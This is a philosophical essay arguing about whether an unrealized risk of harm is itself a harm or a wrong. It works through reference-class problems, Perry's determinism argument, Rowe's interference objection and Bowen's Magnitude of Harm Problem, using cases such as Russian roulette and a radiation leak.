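# Does Only Actual Harm Count? The Case Against Treating Unrealized Risk as a Harm or a Wrong

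## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy, shared with the philosophy of law, that deals with acts that might or might not hurt someone. Much of ordinary life involves such acts, including driving to work, prescribing a drug, and running a chemical plant. The puzzling cases are those in which no injury occurs and nobody notices that one could have. What may be called the outcome-only view holds that risk matters because it tends to lead to injury, so when no injury follows, nothing bad has happened to anyone.

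Philosophers often approach the question through a case that Bowen calls Roulette. Shooter goes into the bedroom where her housemate, Target, is asleep, to play one round of Russian roulette on her. She loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at Target and pulls the trigger. No bullet comes out. Shooter leaves and never plays again, and Target never learns what happened.

Nearly everyone who hears it thinks that something has gone badly wrong. But that reaction could be an answer to any of four questions:

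- Did Shooter harm Target?
- Did Shooter wrong Target?
- Was Shooter's act wrong?
- Is Shooter to blame?

Harm concerns how things went for Target. Shooter wronged Target if Shooter breached a duty owed to Target in particular. A person can do either without the other. In an example from *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017), John sees a car coming and shoves Jane out of its path, hard enough to bruise her. He may have harmed her, but he has not wronged her. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry 2003) gives an example of the opposite case, in which A promises B to turn a pirouette at a certain time and then does not do it. B never relied on the promise and never finds out that A broke it. A has violated B's right to the pirouette, but it would be very implausible to say that A harmed B.

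An act can also be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. A man who burns a great painting that he owns, and that nobody else would ever have seen, perhaps acts wrongly, but it is hard to name anyone with a complaint against him. Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on what the agent had in mind. Suppose somebody had secretly replaced Shooter's toy pistol with the real revolver. Target would have been in the same danger, but Shooter would deserve much less blame, perhaps none. So a philosopher who denies that Shooter harmed Target has not yet taken a position on whether Shooter wronged her, acted wrongly or deserves blame.

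### Pure risk

Roulette is a case of pure risk, meaning a risk that never turns into the harm it threatens and that the person exposed doesn't know about. If the gun had gone off, Target would have been wounded, and no one doubts that a wound is a harm. If Shooter had confessed the next morning, Target might have become afraid, bought a lock, slept at friends' houses or moved out. Shooter would have caused these real losses, but they would have resulted from Target learning about the risk, not from the risk itself. Because the case excludes both kinds of harm, anyone who thinks the night was bad for Target has to attribute that badness to the exposure alone.

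Pure risks are common. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), begins with Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. A pure risk doesn't have to involve a second person. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), describes a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress, and she lives out her life without learning of the condition. Her case is useful to compare with Roulette because it involves danger but no wrongdoer. Someone who is appalled by Roulette but unmoved by the heart condition may be reacting more to what Shooter did than to anything that happened to Target.

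*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reports two more terms from the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. An outcome harm is the injury or loss a person suffers when a risk materializes, such as a bullet wound. A risk harm is the harm that exposure to a risk would be in itself, whether or not the risk materialized. Target suffers no outcome harm. Philosophers disagree about whether she suffers a risk harm, and about whether risk harms exist at all.

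### Harm

Most philosophers who believe in risk harms start from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which defines a harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Interests, in this sense, are components of a person's good. Some are what Feinberg called ulterior interests, the goals around which people build a life, such as a career or political power. Others are welfare interests, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever their goals are. Rowe notes that the philosophers who believe in risk harms have welfare interests in mind.

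A setback is measured against a baseline, and there is no agreement about which baseline to use. Feinberg compared the person's condition with the condition she would have been in if the other person had not acted. Perry compares it with her condition beforehand. Suppose A lights a fire that burns down B's house, but another fire would have reached the house at exactly the same moment if A had not lit one. B is no worse off than she would have been without A's act, so on Feinberg's comparison A did not harm her. Perry finds this plainly mistaken, because B had a house and A's fire destroyed it. For Perry, harm requires a worsening over time, though not every worsening is a harm.

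The other widely used account, called the counterfactual comparative account, defines harm directly by well-being instead of by a list of interests. An event harms a person if and only if she is worse off than she would have been had the event not occurred. The account has no moral content of its own, so a falling tree can harm a hiker, or the hiker's dog, just as a thug can. One version compares the person's well-being all things considered. A weaker version, which appears in *What it means for an event to harm*, counts an event as a limited kind of harm if she would have been better off in some respect without it. A rescuer who has to break a drowning man's arm to save him harms him on the weaker version but not on the stronger one.

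On any of these definitions, Target looks unharmed at first. The next morning, her body, plans and mood are as they were the night before, and as they would have been if Shooter had stayed in bed. A believer in risk harm can accept this and reply that safety, or something close to it, belongs on the list too. Finkelstein appeals to people's preference not to be at risk. John Oberdiek, another philosopher of law, appeals to their interest in having enough safe options to choose between, and Placani appeals to their dignity. The definitions of harm therefore don't settle the dispute, but they do require a believer in risk harm to identify some part of a person's good that exposure to risk by itself makes worse.

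Feinberg recognized a second sense of "harm", in which "A harmed B" means much the same as "A wronged B". In that sense, if Shooter wronged Target, it follows that she harmed her, without any claim about risk. That wins the argument too easily. The question is interesting only if "harm" means a loss to the person and "wrong" means the breach of a duty owed to her.

### Probability

Target had one chance in six of being shot, and that figure can mean two different things.

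An epistemic probability is a measure of how strongly a given body of evidence supports the belief that something will happen. Jane looks at the sky and the forecast, and on that evidence the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6. A meteorologist with a radar image may arrive at 0.9. Neither has made a mistake, because each figure is relative to what its owner has to go on. (Rowe uses a looser notion, "subjective" probability, which is simply how confident a person is. Oberdiek asks instead what the evidence would lead a reasonable person to think, and that is closer to epistemic probability as defined here.)

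An objective probability depends on facts about the world, regardless of what anyone knows. Philosophers in this debate mostly understand it as a relative frequency. In Stefánsson's example, saying that a woman faces a 0.1 risk of a heart attack means that 10% of the people relevantly similar to her have one. The whole group of relevantly similar people is her reference class, and the probability depends on who belongs to it.

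Treating the two kinds of probability as one causes no problems when they agree, as they often do. They differ in Rowe's version of Russian roulette. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who suspects nothing. She has loaded one round that she reasonably believes is live, but it is a blank. On her evidence, Adam has a one in six chance of dying when she pulls the trigger, but his actual chance is zero. In a similar example from Steigleder, Smith finds a pistol on a table, has no idea whether it is loaded, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty. Steigleder concludes that Smith should not have done it, and that his act should be judged by the danger a reasonable person would have had to assume.

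That seems right as a verdict on Smith's conduct, but it is much less clear that it helps with the question of harm. Smith's assumption was reasonable given his own situation, and it is unclear how that could leave the other man worse off. Anyone who says that risk is a harm therefore has to say which kind of probability is harmful.

Risk analysts use the word in a third way. As Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, they often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. A clearer name for this is expected harm. If death scores 60 on some scale, a one-in-six chance of death is an expected harm of 10. If an act could lead to several different harms, its expected harm is the sum of the products for each.

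### The outcome-only view in three claims

With these terms in hand, it becomes possible to take the outcome-only view apart. It consists of three claims:

1. Unrealized risk is not a harm.
2. Imposing unrealized risk on a person does not wrong her.
3. Risk matters morally only as a predictor of outcome harm.

The claim about wronging does not follow from the claim about harm without an extra premise, namely that one person can wrong another only by harming her. The unperformed pirouette already gives a reason to doubt that premise, and Bowen denies it. He argues that risk is not harmful, but he also thinks that Target would feel wronged if she found out, which suggests that Shooter violated her rights. Rowe reaches a similar position using the case of the drunk driver. He holds that the risk does Adam no harm, but that Beth still wrongs him on several plausible theories of wronging. Rowe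 adds that imposing a risk is less objectionable than it would be if it were a harm.

The claim about prediction is also separate from the claims about harm and wronging. Someone can think risk matters only because of the injuries it leads to and still think that a risk without an injury can wrong a person. Perry, for example, holds that people can have a right that others not put them at risk, and he traces that right to their more basic interest in not being injured. On his view, all the importance of the risk comes from the injury, but the duty not to impose the risk is still owed to the person who might be injured. Someone can also agree that pure risk neither harms nor wrongs anyone but reject the claim about prediction, because they think recklessness is bad in itself, for instance as a form of contempt for other people.

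None of the three claims implies that Shooter should be excused. A defender of the outcome-only view can say that her act was wrong, because it carried a large expected harm and there was nothing to gain by it, and can blame her as severely as anyone else would. But the defender cannot say that Target has a grievance. On this view, Target has no more to complain of than a stranger in another town, even though Shooter pointed the gun at her. Many people will find this the hardest part of the view to accept. It follows from the claim about wronging, and the claim about harm alone does not imply it.

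Finkelstein, Oberdiek in his later work, Placani and Stefánsson hold that at least some pure risks are harms. Perry, Bowen and Rowe deny this but allow that imposing a risk can wrong someone. So do Parr and Slavny (2019), who hold in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that imposing a pure risk is sometimes wrong and object to explaining this by harm. Heidi Hurd comes closest to the outcome-only view, because she argues that calling the risk of a wrong a wrong is circular. Placani takes the same reasoning to apply to harm.

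Perry is the best-known opponent of the idea that risk is a harm, but he does not support the whole outcome-only view, because his argument concerns the first claim and he does not hold the second.

The claims also differ a good deal in how widely philosophers accept them. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou thinks that unwanted risks can be harms but concedes that the dominant view is that they cannot. On wronging, opinion seems to lean the other way. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm, even though attempts to say exactly what the right involves run into notorious puzzles.

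## Why Perry holds that risk is not a harm

In *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility*, a 1995 chapter in a book on the philosophy of tort law, Perry argues that neither an epistemic nor an objective probability can be a harm in itself. As part of the argument, he considers the possibility that determinism is true and works out what this would mean for the idea of risk harm. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards.

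Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, follow the chapter closely. In their account the argument has roughly these steps:

1. If exposure to a risk is a harm in itself, it must be harmful because of either an epistemic probability or an objective one.
2. Suppose the evidence supported a 0.25 probability of injury, but the objective probability, unknown to anyone, was zero. It was reasonable to think that somebody had imposed a risk. In fact nobody had, and it is implausible that anyone suffered a harm. So an epistemic probability is not a harm.
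3. An objective probability is a relative frequency, so the probability that an act will injure someone varies with its reference class.
4. If determinism is true, every act belongs to a class so narrow that either all of its members cause injury or none do. Relative to that class, the probability of injury is one or zero.
5. So if the narrowest class is the right one, an act that injured nobody imposed no risk.
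6. If some wider class is the right one, all that picks it out is the current state of our knowledge.
7. Whether somebody suffered a harm does not depend on the state of our knowledge.
8. So a risk that leads to no injury is not a harm.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a town's tap water contains a solvent that makes a quarter of those who drink it ill. A week later, the laboratory finds that it mixed up its samples and the water was always clean. On the evidence available that week, everyone in town had a 0.25 probability of illness. Some people heard the news and worried, which was bad for them. But those who hadn't heard it were drinking clean water, so it would be strange to say that they suffered a loss during the week or that the correction gave anything back to them.

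So anyone who believes that risk is a harm needs probabilities that do not depend on evidence, but these can depend on the choice of reference class. In Roulette, one in six fires a bullet among all trigger-pulls with one live round in six chambers. But Shooter's round was in a particular chamber and the hammer fell on another, and no trigger-pull with the round and the hammer in exactly those positions fires a bullet. Both frequencies are true. If the narrower one counts, Target was in no danger, although the bullet may have been only a chamber away.

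Perry denies that one in six is simply the right figure for a revolver, because "there is nothing magical about the particular reference class selected". People generally use the narrowest class whose frequency they can find out with some accuracy. Shooter couldn't see into the cylinder, so she had to use the class of all such trigger-pulls. With an X-ray machine she could have used a narrower one. Bowen (2022) makes a related point about consistency in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. Anyone who says, once a gun has gone off, that the probability of a shot must really have been one also has to say, when a gun merely clicks, that the probability was really zero, and a zero risk does no harm.

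### A hundred people and a radiation leak

Suppose a faulty machine in a hospital exposes 100 people to radiation, and 25 of them later fall ill. Ruth is one of the 75 who stay well, and she never hears about the leak, so hers is a pure risk. How likely she was to fall ill depends on which people she is grouped with.

| Ruth's reference class | People in the class | People who fall ill | Probability |
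|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Those without a certain gene variant | 70 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Those without the variant who stood far from the machine | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Those exactly like Ruth in every respect that affects the outcome | Ruth and anyone like her | 0 | 0 |

Researchers might work their way down this table over twenty years. If the risk was a harm to Ruth, and a larger risk is a larger harm, then the harm seems to shrink each time they publish. Paul, another of the 100, carries the gene variant. Since 18 of the 30 carriers fall ill, discovering the variant raises his figure from 0.25 to 0.6. But he is one of the 12 carriers who stay well, so if determinism is true, complete knowledge would bring his figure down to zero too. These figures would change even though nothing had happened to Ruth or Paul.

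Someone who believes that risk is a harm will naturally reply that only the estimates changed, and that the researchers were finding out how large the harm had been. This reply requires a correct class that determines the size of the harm, and the research seems to be heading towards the last row, where the harm was zero all along. To stop at an earlier row, the believer needs a reason other than that the researchers happened to stop there.

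One could instead fix the class by what people knew when the leak occurred. Ruth's risk harm would then stay at 0.25 of an illness whatever anyone discovered later, but this doesn't explain why knowledge should matter to her condition at all. Suppose an identical leak occurred on the same day at a second hospital, in a country where doctors already knew about the gene, and affected a patient physically just like Ruth. On this proposal, the second patient would suffer less than half the harm that Ruth does, only because her doctors knew about the gene.

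The total expected harm, however, doesn't depend on the class. If falling ill counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm to the whole group is 100 × 25, or 2,500. Splitting the group by the gene gives 30 × 60 plus 70 × 10, which is also 2,500. The actual harm is the same, since 25 people fall ill at 100 units each. The choice of class changes only how the total is divided among individuals. A hospital can therefore ignore the problem if it only wants to know how much illness such a leak causes, but someone who says that Ruth in particular suffered a harm can't, because that claim is about her share.

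Handfield and Pisciotta find these results odd, but do not think they show that the idea of risk harm is incoherent. They also find Perry's view far more plausible than its rival as an account of negligence law. Their assessment seems fair. Someone determined to keep risk harms could accept that they have no definite size, or that discoveries can revise them, but it is hard to think of any other harm like that. A broken leg may turn out to be worse than the first X-ray suggested, but the break itself was definite all along.

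Claire Finkelstein, who holds that risk is a harm, replies that Perry's scenario matters only if outcome harms are the only harms that people can be compensated for, according to an essay in the student journal Lex Loci (2013). But the question of whether people should be compensated for risk harms arises only if such harms exist.

A more awkward problem for Perry is that people ordinarily distinguish between someone who was lucky and someone who was never in danger. If Shooter's revolver had held only a blank, most people would say that Target had never been in danger of a bullet. If one of the other chambers had held a live round, they would say that she had a lucky escape. Relative to the narrowest reference class, the probability of a bullet is zero in both cases. Perry can explain why people draw the distinction, since they rarely know which chamber holds the round, but he has to deny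 that it marks any difference in how Target fared. Some readers will accept this easily because she is equally well the next morning either way, while others will feel that the argument has explained away what it was supposed to assess.

### What the actor ought to have known

In 2007, Perry took the point about knowledge further and argued that risk imposition is itself a moral notion. To say what risk A imposed on B, for moral purposes, one has to make assumptions about what somebody in A's position ought to have known and believed when A acted, and which assumptions are appropriate is a moral question. Perry therefore denies that the size and character of the risk are matters of ordinary fact or science.

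Two versions of the hospital leak show what this means. In one, a radiographer leaves a shutter open. She has been trained and ought to know that such exposure makes about a quarter of people ill, so she has imposed a 0.25 risk on each of the 100. In the other, a lost visitor leans on an unmarked switch and opens the same shutter. Nobody could expect him to know what the switch did. It sounds wrong to say that he imposed a 0.25 risk on anyone, though the same radiation reaches the same people.

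Handfield and Pisciotta take the relevant probability to be the one an agent could reasonably be expected to arrive at, given shared standards of reasoning. They don't use the radiographer's own estimate, because she might have calculated badly or not at all. They note that the relevant probability can change over time even if the physical facts do not. An accident that nobody could have foreseen gives no ground for a negligence claim, but an accident of exactly the same type may do so once knowledge has advanced.

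A measure like this is well suited to judging the radiographer, and Handfield and Pisciotta argue that it can support a claim that she acted wrongfully even if risk is not a harm. But it is a poor measure of what happened to Ruth. If the risk were a loss to Ruth, the size of that loss would depend on the training of whoever opened the shutter. The size of a real loss doesn't depend on what the person who caused it should have known. A pedestrian's broken leg is equally severe whether or not the driver should have seen her.

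The 2007 point, however, applies only to imposed risks. Nobody imposed the danger that Stefánsson's woman with the heart condition faces, so there is no actor whose duties of knowledge could determine how large it is. Someone who thinks risk is a harm could also drop the moral notion of risk and say that the harm is a physical chance, which is the same for Ruth whether the radiographer or the visitor opened the shutter. Only the 1995 argument's claims about frequencies and determinism apply to that proposal. If someone could defend a single correct reference class, much of the argument would fail.

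### Rowe's version of the argument

Rowe argues that even a correct reference class wouldn't make risk a harm. He assumes that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world, so he doesn't need Perry's claim that determinism leaves only chances of zero or one. His central point, which he calls the interference objection, is that a risk of harm cannot in itself interfere with a person's interests, and so cannot set them back.

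For probabilities that depend on someone's beliefs or evidence, Rowe relies on the case in which Beth unknowingly loads a blank and pulls the trigger on Adam. If the hammer had fallen on the blank, Adam would have been unhurt, but Beth would have taken the smoke as confirmation that she had shot him. The one-in-six risk exists only as her degree of belief, and Rowe writes that a "credence itself cannot plausibly set back anything". Perry's case of the 0.25 probability supports the same conclusion, but Rowe adds the reason that Beth's estimate has no effect on Adam.

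Oberdiek offers a possible answer. If Beth lays a trap on a path, she seems to take something from Adam even if he never goes that way, because he can no longer walk there safely. Rowe agrees that a trap makes the path worse, but an estimate of probability is in somebody's mind, not on the path like the trap. The fact that Adam loses the use of his bench once he notices the gun doesn't help either, because he has then learned of the risk, and any fear or disruption that follows is a different sort of harm.

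The objection is too strong as a general rule about minds. Stefánsson suggests in a footnote that Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth's loving him, though her love would exist only in her mind. If so, she could set back that interest by ceasing to love him, without touching him. Rowe needs a narrower claim about estimates of probability, and that claim seems defensible. Adam might reasonably mind that Beth is willing to kill him, but it would be odd for him to mind, as a separate matter, that she put the chance at one in six.

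Objective chances need a different treatment, so Rowe invents a case called Deadly Bingo. Beth has a lottery machine with twenty numbered balls, wired to a gun that points at Adam on his bench. If the machine draws ball 13, the gun fires. Adam knows nothing about it. Suppose the machine is running and ball 13 will not come up. Rowe asks when the harm to Adam would begin if the risk were a harm.

The harm can't begin when Beth builds the machine, because there is no risk until she turns it on. It can't begin when the machine draws a ball either, because by then the result is settled and no risk is left. That leaves the time when the balls are tumbling. Here Rowe introduces a perfect predictor, who knows all the prior causes and foresees that ball 13 won't come out. This knowledge doesn't interfere with the machine, so if there was an objective chance before, there still is. Rowe thinks that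 a guardian who looks after Adam's interests and has heard the prediction wouldn't pay anything to have the machine stopped. But if the chance were itself a harm to Adam, then, other things being equal, she ought to want to spare him from it.

The guardian example separates two reasons for paying that usually occur together, reducing the expected outcome harm and removing the risk itself. Without the prediction, she would certainly pay. If the machine draws a single ball and death counts as 60 units of harm, Adam faces an expected harm of 60 ÷ 20, or 3 units, so even someone who thinks that only outcomes matter would advise her to pay. Her willingness to pay is therefore no evidence of risk harm. Once she has the prediction, the expected outcome harm on her information is zero, and anything she still paid would have to be for removing the risk itself. Someone who believes in risk harm can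 insist that she should pay a little even then, but it is hard to say what she would get for the money.

### Whether Stefánsson answers Perry

Stefánsson thinks the trouble comes from treating objective probabilities as frequencies. He borrows an alternative from the philosopher Richard Bradley, on which an objective probability is how confident an ideal reasoner would be with the fullest possible knowledge of "all the relevant facts". No such reasoner needs to exist, because the facts determine what the best possible judgement would be, whether or not anyone makes it.

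This lets him answer the interference objection. A probability in this sense isn't Beth's degree of belief, and it may not be anyone's. Stefánsson compares it to temperature, which the facts also fully determine. A high temperature can make it unsafe for someone to run, and a high probability of a heart attack can likewise set back her interest in safety even if she doesn't know about it. He also answers the timing question by saying that Beth begins to harm Adam when she presses the start button, provided that this makes it objectively possible for the machine to draw ball 13.

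The comparison with temperature shows that a probability can be a fact about the world, but it is less clear that it shows how a probability could make anyone worse off. Heat damages a runner by acting on her body. If she stays indoors on a hot day and comes to no harm, a run would still have been unsafe, but only in the sense that it would have been likely to injure her. The two sides disagree about whether such a fact is bad for someone who suffers no injury. Rowe had already granted that the lottery machine is independent of anyone's mind, but said that its workings are as separate from Adam's welfare as Beth's beliefs are.

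The perfect predictor is a harder test. Stefánsson responds that if such a predictor is possible, then the best possible judgement is a perfect one. The predictor is certain that ball 13 will stay in the machine, so the objective probability of its coming out is zero. Adam therefore faces no objective risk, and his case cannot show that risk is harmless.

This works as a reply to Rowe, who needed the chance and the prediction to exist together, but it concedes almost everything to Perry. Perry claimed that in a deterministic world, on the most exact description, an act that injures nobody had a zero probability of injuring anyone. Stefánsson reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If determinism is true and perfect prediction is possible, every risk that comes to nothing had an objective probability of zero, so there are no pure risks. In his own example, the woman with the heart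 condition never meets enough stress to kill her. A perfect predictor would know this, so on his definition she was never at risk. No case in such a world would refute the thesis that a pure risk can be a harm, but the thesis would have nothing to apply to.

But Stefánsson says his conclusion holds whether or not the world is deterministic. To get a pure risk in a deterministic world, he has to suppose that perfect prediction is impossible even though the future is fixed. Perhaps no physically possible reasoner could measure the balls finely enough, or calculate fast enough, to know which one would come out. The best possible judgement might then be one in twenty. New discoveries would not change that figure, because they don't change the limits of all possible knowledge, so the proposal would meet half of Perry's complaint.

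Perry objected to a class chosen by the state of our knowledge partly because the class is unstable, but mainly because ignorance is the wrong sort of thing to make somebody worse off. The second objection remains, and replacing human ignorance with the ignorance of the best possible reasoner does not obviously help. If the bullet is in another chamber, why should it matter to Target that nobody could have found this out? Rowe anticipates a reply of this kind and says that it falls back into the subjective understanding of risk. That is a little unfair to Stefánsson, whose probabilities don't vary from one person to another. But in a deterministic world, those probabilities are intermediate because the reasoner lacks certain facts.

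The phrase "all the relevant facts" raises the reference class problem in another form. If the position of the bullet in the cylinder is a relevant fact, the probability of a shot in Roulette was zero. If it isn't, Stefánsson would need to explain why without appealing to what people usually know about revolvers.

### If the world is not deterministic

This changes if some events have no sufficient cause. Suppose Beth wires her gun to a detector so that the gun fires at Adam if a radioactive atom decays within the hour. The atom has an even chance of decaying, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about it or its surroundings settles in advance whether it will. The hour passes without a shot. However finely one describes the set-up, the probability of a shot was still one half. There is now a correct reference class, the class of set-ups exactly like this one, and it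 does not depend on what anyone knows. The class has to include possible repetitions as well as actual ones, because a class with a single member has a frequency of zero or one whatever the physics.

Perry's 1995 argument, as Handfield and Pisciotta present it, does not apply to this case. No predictor could have told the guardian what the atom would do. Stefánsson is right that Rowe's reasoning may not make much sense for a process of this kind. If the world contains real chance, it also contains pure risks that no further knowledge would remove.

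Even in an indeterministic world, however, Target may not suffer a risk harm. Shooter's bullet was in a definite chamber before she pulled the trigger. Even if a chance event had helped to put it there, that event was over by the time Target was in the line of fire. The probability that the gun would shoot Target, given all the facts at that moment, was therefore still zero or extremely close to it. Ruth's case might be different, because chance may affect whether radiation damages a particular cell. Deadly Bingo is hard to classify because tumbling balls magnify tiny differences in their starting positions, and it is unclear how far the result is open when Beth presses the button. A theory on which Adam suffers a risk harm from the atom but Target suffers none from the revolver would exclude the case that led most people to believe in risk harms.

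One way to defend the Roulette example is to argue that chance and determinism are compatible, as Rowe assumes. Stefánsson mentions one such theory in a footnote, Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer's account of "Humean chances." On this account, roughly, chances are part of the best overall summary of what happens in the world. A good summary might give revolvers of a certain kind a one-in-six chance of firing because that efficiently describes a great many trigger-pulls, even if the laws of mechanics determine each one. Target's one-in-six chance would then be a real feature of the world. The account would also answer Perry's worry about knowledge, because the best summary doesn't depend on how much of it anyone has discovered.

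But if chances of this sort can exist alongside facts that settle the outcome, the guardian can accept that ball 13 has a one in twenty chance of coming up and also know for certain that it won't. She again has no evident reason to pay, and Rowe's argument is strongest here. Anyone who thinks risk is a harm therefore has to choose between a kind of chance that applies to Roulette and a kind that rules out the guardian's prediction.

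Even in the case of the atom, showing that Adam faced a real chance of death does not show that the chance was bad for him. After the hour has passed, he is in the same condition as he would have been in without the detector. He has lost something only if safety was a good he had, apart from the injuries it prevents.

### The interest in not being at risk

Perry took up this question in 2003. He described his earlier conclusion as resting on the "peculiar epistemic character of risk" and qualified it with an argument about interests that does not depend on any premise about determinism or frequencies. Perry argues that people have core interests, including health, freedom of movement, dignity and the physical integrity of the body, and that they derive other interests from these. Because I have an interest in your not injuring me, I also have an interest in your not trying to, and in your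 not doing things that might injure me. Perry calls these derived interests second-order interests and holds that setting them back is not a harm, though a person can have a right that protects them.

Perry adds that there could be still higher-order interests, and that people are less inclined to speak of harm the further one goes. A pedestrian has an interest in not being hit by a driver. She therefore has an interest in him not driving drunk, which gives her an interest in the barman not serving him a fifth whisky, and perhaps one in the bar closing early. Suppose the barman pours the whisky and the driver then walks home. Hardly anyone would say that the barman harmed the pedestrian. If that is right, setting back some of these interests is not a harm. Perry proposes that only setting back the first is a harm, because that interest is valuable in itself, while each of the others is a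 means of protecting another interest.

Bowen reaches much the same conclusion from a theory of wellbeing. Finkelstein holds that risk harms people because they prefer not to be at risk. In 2007 Perry objected that people "can prefer or disprefer almost anything", including a risky situation over a safe one. Bowen doesn't think this objection weakens Finkelstein's view much, because if a good life consists in getting what one wants, then a risk doesn't harm someone who doesn't mind it.

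Other critics of the preference view have argued that the desires that matter are the ones people would have if they knew all the facts, and that for someone who knows all the facts there are no risks, only injuries that will happen and injuries that won't. Bowen replies with the example of a man who wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed an allergy that makes him ill half the time. He could know about the allergy and how often it strikes without knowing whether it will strike today, so judged ex ante, with that much information, he still faces a risk. But as Bowen acknowledges in a footnote, if determinism is true, a man who knew *everything* beforehand could work out what today's slice would do. So the theory can require only reasonably full information, which again leaves open how much information to count.

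Bowen thinks the objection that succeeds is that the desire not to be at risk is derivative. In an example he takes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go. The snow did him no good, because he had wanted it only for the skiing. Bowen's other example involves two worlds in which he wants an apple and gets it. In one of them the apple is out of reach, so he also wants a ladder and gets one. If satisfying derivative desires made life better, he would be better off in the world where he needs the ladder, which is absurd. People seem to want to avoid risk in the way that Dan wants snow. Target wants not to be at risk of a bullet because she doesn't want a bullet in her. If no bullet hits her, the frustrated derivative desire doesn't make her worse off.

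Bowen allows that someone might want to avoid risk for its own sake. Risk might then harm that person but not a neighbour who only wants to avoid injury, even if Shooter plays the same game with both of them. This result is odd, but a theory that ties wellbeing to desire could accept it. Zhou still defends a theory of this kind, but calls the claim that there is no such thing as risk harm arguably the most formidable objection to it.

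Placani makes a different objection, that Perry's argument from core interests assumes its conclusion. Perry asks the reader to suppose that a risk sets back no core interest, and then concludes that it does no harm. The supposition is less objectionable in context, because Perry has just said that a risk can set back a core interest, for instance by frightening someone badly or subjecting her to an indignity, and he is setting such cases aside to ask about the risk alone. But Placani is right that Perry's positive case is thin. It consists of what Perry calls a strong intuition and a view about what the concept of harm includes. Perry also places the burden of proof on his opponents, who he thinks need a moral argument that an instrumental interest can matter as much as a fundamental one.

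Placani argues that some risks set back a core interest directly. Attacking someone denies her equal standing, which damages her interest in dignity whether or not the attack succeeds. In one of Placani's cases, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, but a passing car blocks the shot. Placani holds that the mother is worse off, and since Perry counts dignity as a core interest, he could agree that she suffered a harm. It is much less obvious that the harm was the risk. Rowe replies that an act can be an affront to someone's dignity without any objective chance of injury. When Beth pulls the trigger, she treats Adam's life as hers to gamble with, and she does so just as much if the cylinder holds a blank as if it holds a live round. So if treating him this way harms him, it can do so when he is in no danger of being shot.

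## The problem of counting both the risk and the outcome

Suppose that Perry and Rowe are wrong and being at risk is a loss. People who get hurt have nearly always been at risk first, so anyone who accepts this view has to decide whether to count the risk in addition to the injury. Either choice leads to odd results.

The best-known account of the loss comes from Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of injury, and on her view a person's life goes better when she gets what she prefers and worse when she doesn't. In a passage that Rowe quotes, Finkelstein writes that "agents have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", and she holds that whoever imposes such a risk damages that interest and lowers the victim's welfare. She means objective risks, so the victim doesn't need to know about them. Target would prefer that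 nobody fire a revolver at her. Shooter frustrated that preference, so on this account Target was worse off even though she slept through the night.

This account has some merit. Many people think that things a person never discovers, such as a friend's betrayal, can make their life go worse, and an undiscovered danger might do the same. The account also explains why a large risk seems worse than a small one, since people usually have a stronger preference against the large one.

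Finkelstein argues similarly that because people prefer having a chance of a benefit to not having one, the chance is itself a benefit. But suppose a friend secretly enters Target in a prize draw. She doesn't win and never hears about it. The friend meant well, but few people would say he did her any good. This case is the mirror image of a pure risk, and it is easier to judge calmly because no one is in danger.

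### Two victims of the same injury

Bowen's main objection to all theories of risk harm begins with a case in which someone called Threatener exposes two people to a risk of the same electric shock. The first has a 0.5 chance of being shocked and the second has a 0.25 chance. Bowen counts the shock as a harm of 100 and, for illustration, sets the harm of each risk equal to the expected harm, which is 50 for the first person and 25 for the second. If neither is shocked, the first has still been harmed more, as a believer in risk harm would expect.

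If both receive the shock, however, the totals are 150 and 125. This is hard to believe, because the two have the same burns and will take the same time to recover. Most people would say they suffered equally. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem.

The objection doesn't depend on his figures. If risk harm were only a tenth of expected harm, the totals would be closer, at 105 and 102.5, but they would still differ. Any rule on which a greater risk is a greater harm will give the first victim the higher total. A rule on which all risks are equally harmful would avoid this, but it would make a one-in-a-million chance of a shock as bad as a one-in-two chance.

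Bowen adds in a footnote that a large enough risk could make up for a smaller injury. On his illustrative figures, a person who suffers an injury of 80 after a risk of 0.5625 has a total of 80 + 45, or 125. The second victim, whose injury was 100, has the same total. The two would then have suffered equal harm, although the second victim was plainly worse off.

Simple addition also gives strange results when the harm is almost certain. A victim who had a 0.99 chance of the shock, and received it, would have a total harm of 199, with 99 for the risk and 100 for the shock. If Threatener had made the shock certain, there would have been no risk in the ordinary sense, and the total would have been 100. So a 1% chance of escape that didn't spare her the shock would have nearly doubled the harm to her. One could avoid this jump by treating certainty as the largest risk, but then every injury that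 was bound to happen would count twice.

A believer in risk harm could reply that people who call the two victims "equally harmed" are thinking only of the shocks, which are equal, and not of the risk harms. Bowen answers that we can easily remove this ambiguity by asking whether the first victim suffered more harm *all things considered*, and the answer still seems to be no.

That answer is significant because people readily add an earlier loss to an injury when they recognize it as a loss. Suppose the first victim had known about the wires and spent an hour in terror before the current came on. Nearly everyone would agree that she had a worse time overall than someone who received the same shock without warning. If they don't add anything for an hour of danger she knew nothing about, it is probably because they don't regard the danger as a loss.

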